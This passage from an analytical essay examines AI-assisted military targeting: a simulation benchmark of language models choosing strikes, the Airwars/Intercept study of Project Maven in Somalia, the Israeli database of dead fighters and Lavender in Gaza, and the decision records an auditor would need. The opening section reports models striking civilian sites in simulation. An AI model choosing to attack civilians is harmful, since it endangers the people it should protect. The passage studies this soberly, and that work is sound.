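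Drinkall acknowledges that the study has no human baseline and that its list of actions, half of which are strikes, may have encouraged aggression. All three models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about the models that armed forces can buy today, but the method would work just as well with newer ones.

For the rules on time and doubt, the larger limitation is that the action list fixes every target's category. A hospital remains a civilian hospital throughout the simulation. A model that strikes it has not misidentified it, so the benchmark measures models' willingness to attack civilians but not their ability to recognise them. Drinkall notes that the simulation does not include uncertain information. Models therefore never have to judge whether a man still belongs to an armed group or notice that a report is eight months old. Drinkall also describes a study by Mavi and colleagues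 that gave models openly unlawful targeting orders and counted refusals, which again tests obedience to a known rule.

A benchmark for the two rules could use the dated files described above. The model would receive a file, assign a status and name the check it would order next. The tester would then add one report and ask again. Scoring the answers would be harder than counting strikes on hospitals, because the right answer is often "not settled", but the test would measure something much closer to what a targeting officer needs from such a system.

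### Maven in Somalia

Some analysts have looked for the effects of targeting software in records of past strikes. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), a report by The Intercept and Airwars, compares American strikes in Somalia before and after Project Maven arrived there. Maven began as a Pentagon programme to detect people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. According to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, it reached Somalia's Baledogle airbase in December 2017.

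The comparison uses Airwars' records of alleged American strikes over the two years on either side of that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises The Intercept's figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

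Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were many more strikes. At the earlier rate of 25 deaths in 64 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes would account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher average number of deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the first period had so few strikes that chance alone could easily explain the difference.

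Maven may have contributed to the larger number of strikes, since it was meant to find more targets and speed up attacks. But The Intercept names other causes. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. The earlier period was not a stable baseline either, because the Obama administration had widened the grounds for strikes in 2016, according to The War Horse.

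The counts depend on which strikes Airwars attributes to the United States. The two periods include at least 104 civilian deaths, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 for the whole campaign since 2007. The figure of 91 covers only strikes that are declared or likely to be American, so the count for the two periods presumably includes some strikes with weaker attribution. Official figures are no more reliable. The Intercept (2020) reported that by early 2020 Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade, the woman and child near El Buur.

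A Palantir spokesperson told The Intercept and Airwars that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The article contains no reply from the Pentagon. It fairly concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data do not show that Maven increased harm either, and The Intercept accepts that secrecy about which strikes used AI makes firm conclusions "nigh impossible".

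The report's account of a single attack better shows how software can contribute to a mistake. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. The strike killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who says they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. Even if Barakat is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, so a test that counted correct vehicle detections would have recorded a success.

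A civilian death does not show that the software picked the wrong person, even when the military confirms that it used AI. In February 2024 Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq, which Airwars calls the first such public statement about individual American strikes. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. He may have been a bystander near a correctly identified target. If so, any mistake concerned precautions or proportionality.

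A stronger study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes from the same months that did not. The Pentagon would have to disclose which strikes used Maven, but the available information has been shrinking. DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, writes that in 2025 Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm.

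### An Israeli database of dead fighters

Evidence from Gaza has the same weakness. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli intelligence database of more than 47,000 people whom the army considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. In May 2025 the database listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead. Gaza's health ministry had by then counted about 53,000 deaths. The journalists concluded that named fighters made up 17 per cent of the dead and the other 83 per cent were civilians. The Israeli military told the Guardian that the figures were incorrect but did not specify which.

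The method counts every dead person as a civilian unless the army had listed them as a dead fighter. The army may have killed fighters whose names it never learned, and civilians who joined the fighting without belonging to a group would not be on the list. Israeli officials had publicly claimed that up to 20,000 militants were dead, which would make fighters 38 per cent of the total. The ministry's count omits bodies still under the rubble, which adds uncertainty in the other direction.

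Neither percentage is an error rate for Lavender. The dead include relatives and neighbours of correctly identified fighters, people killed in strikes on buildings, and people killed in attacks in which Lavender played no part. The database also may not reliably show who was a fighter, since the army compiled it from its own intelligence. If the army had mistakenly listed a rescue worker as a fighter, his death would count as a success.

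### The records an auditor would need

An outside auditor could get further with records made at the time of each decision. Mark Kelly's Senate bill would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions, but Just Security finds that the proposals give little guidance on what those records should contain. For the rules on time and doubt, they would need at least the following:

| Record | What the auditor could check |
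|---|---|
| Software version, training list and legal definitions in use | Whether retraining or a broader definition changed who was marked |
| Each change of threshold, with the time, the person responsible and the reason | Whether the army lowered it because it was short of targets |
| Each piece of evidence, with the time of the event and the time of receipt | What the attacker could have known |
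| The display as the officer saw it | Whether signs of doubt or civilian status were visible |
| What the officer opened, for how long, and the reason for the decision | Whether the review added anything to the score |
| Names that officers rejected, left unsettled or removed | Error rates beyond the people attacked, and removal times |
| Links between recommendations, strikes and later findings | Which strikes used the software, and with what result |

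The auditor should be able to load an old file into the version of the software used at the time and get the same output. If the army has kept only the latest version, nobody can tell whether a man's score rose because of something he did or because of an update. The system should also add corrections as new entries without overwriting old ones, and send a copy to an office outside the targeting unit, so that officers cannot rewrite a file after a bad strike.

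Some of the material may belong to the supplier. Goussac and Liivoja found that contracts and proprietary claims can stop companies from sharing performance data with governments, so an army has to secure access when it buys the system. The army will also want to keep most of the records secret, partly for legitimate reasons. The records reveal informants and surveillance methods, and they contain private details about large numbers of civilians. Auditors with security clearance could examine the full files and publish summary figures, such as the median review time and the number of people removed from the list after new evidence.

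The campaign group Article 36 wants states to disclose the AI targeting functions they use and any harm that results. Publishing totals of officers' decisions would meet part of that demand. In the dispute over Lavender, such totals could show how many names officers approved within 20 seconds and how many they rejected because they were unsure the man was a fighter.
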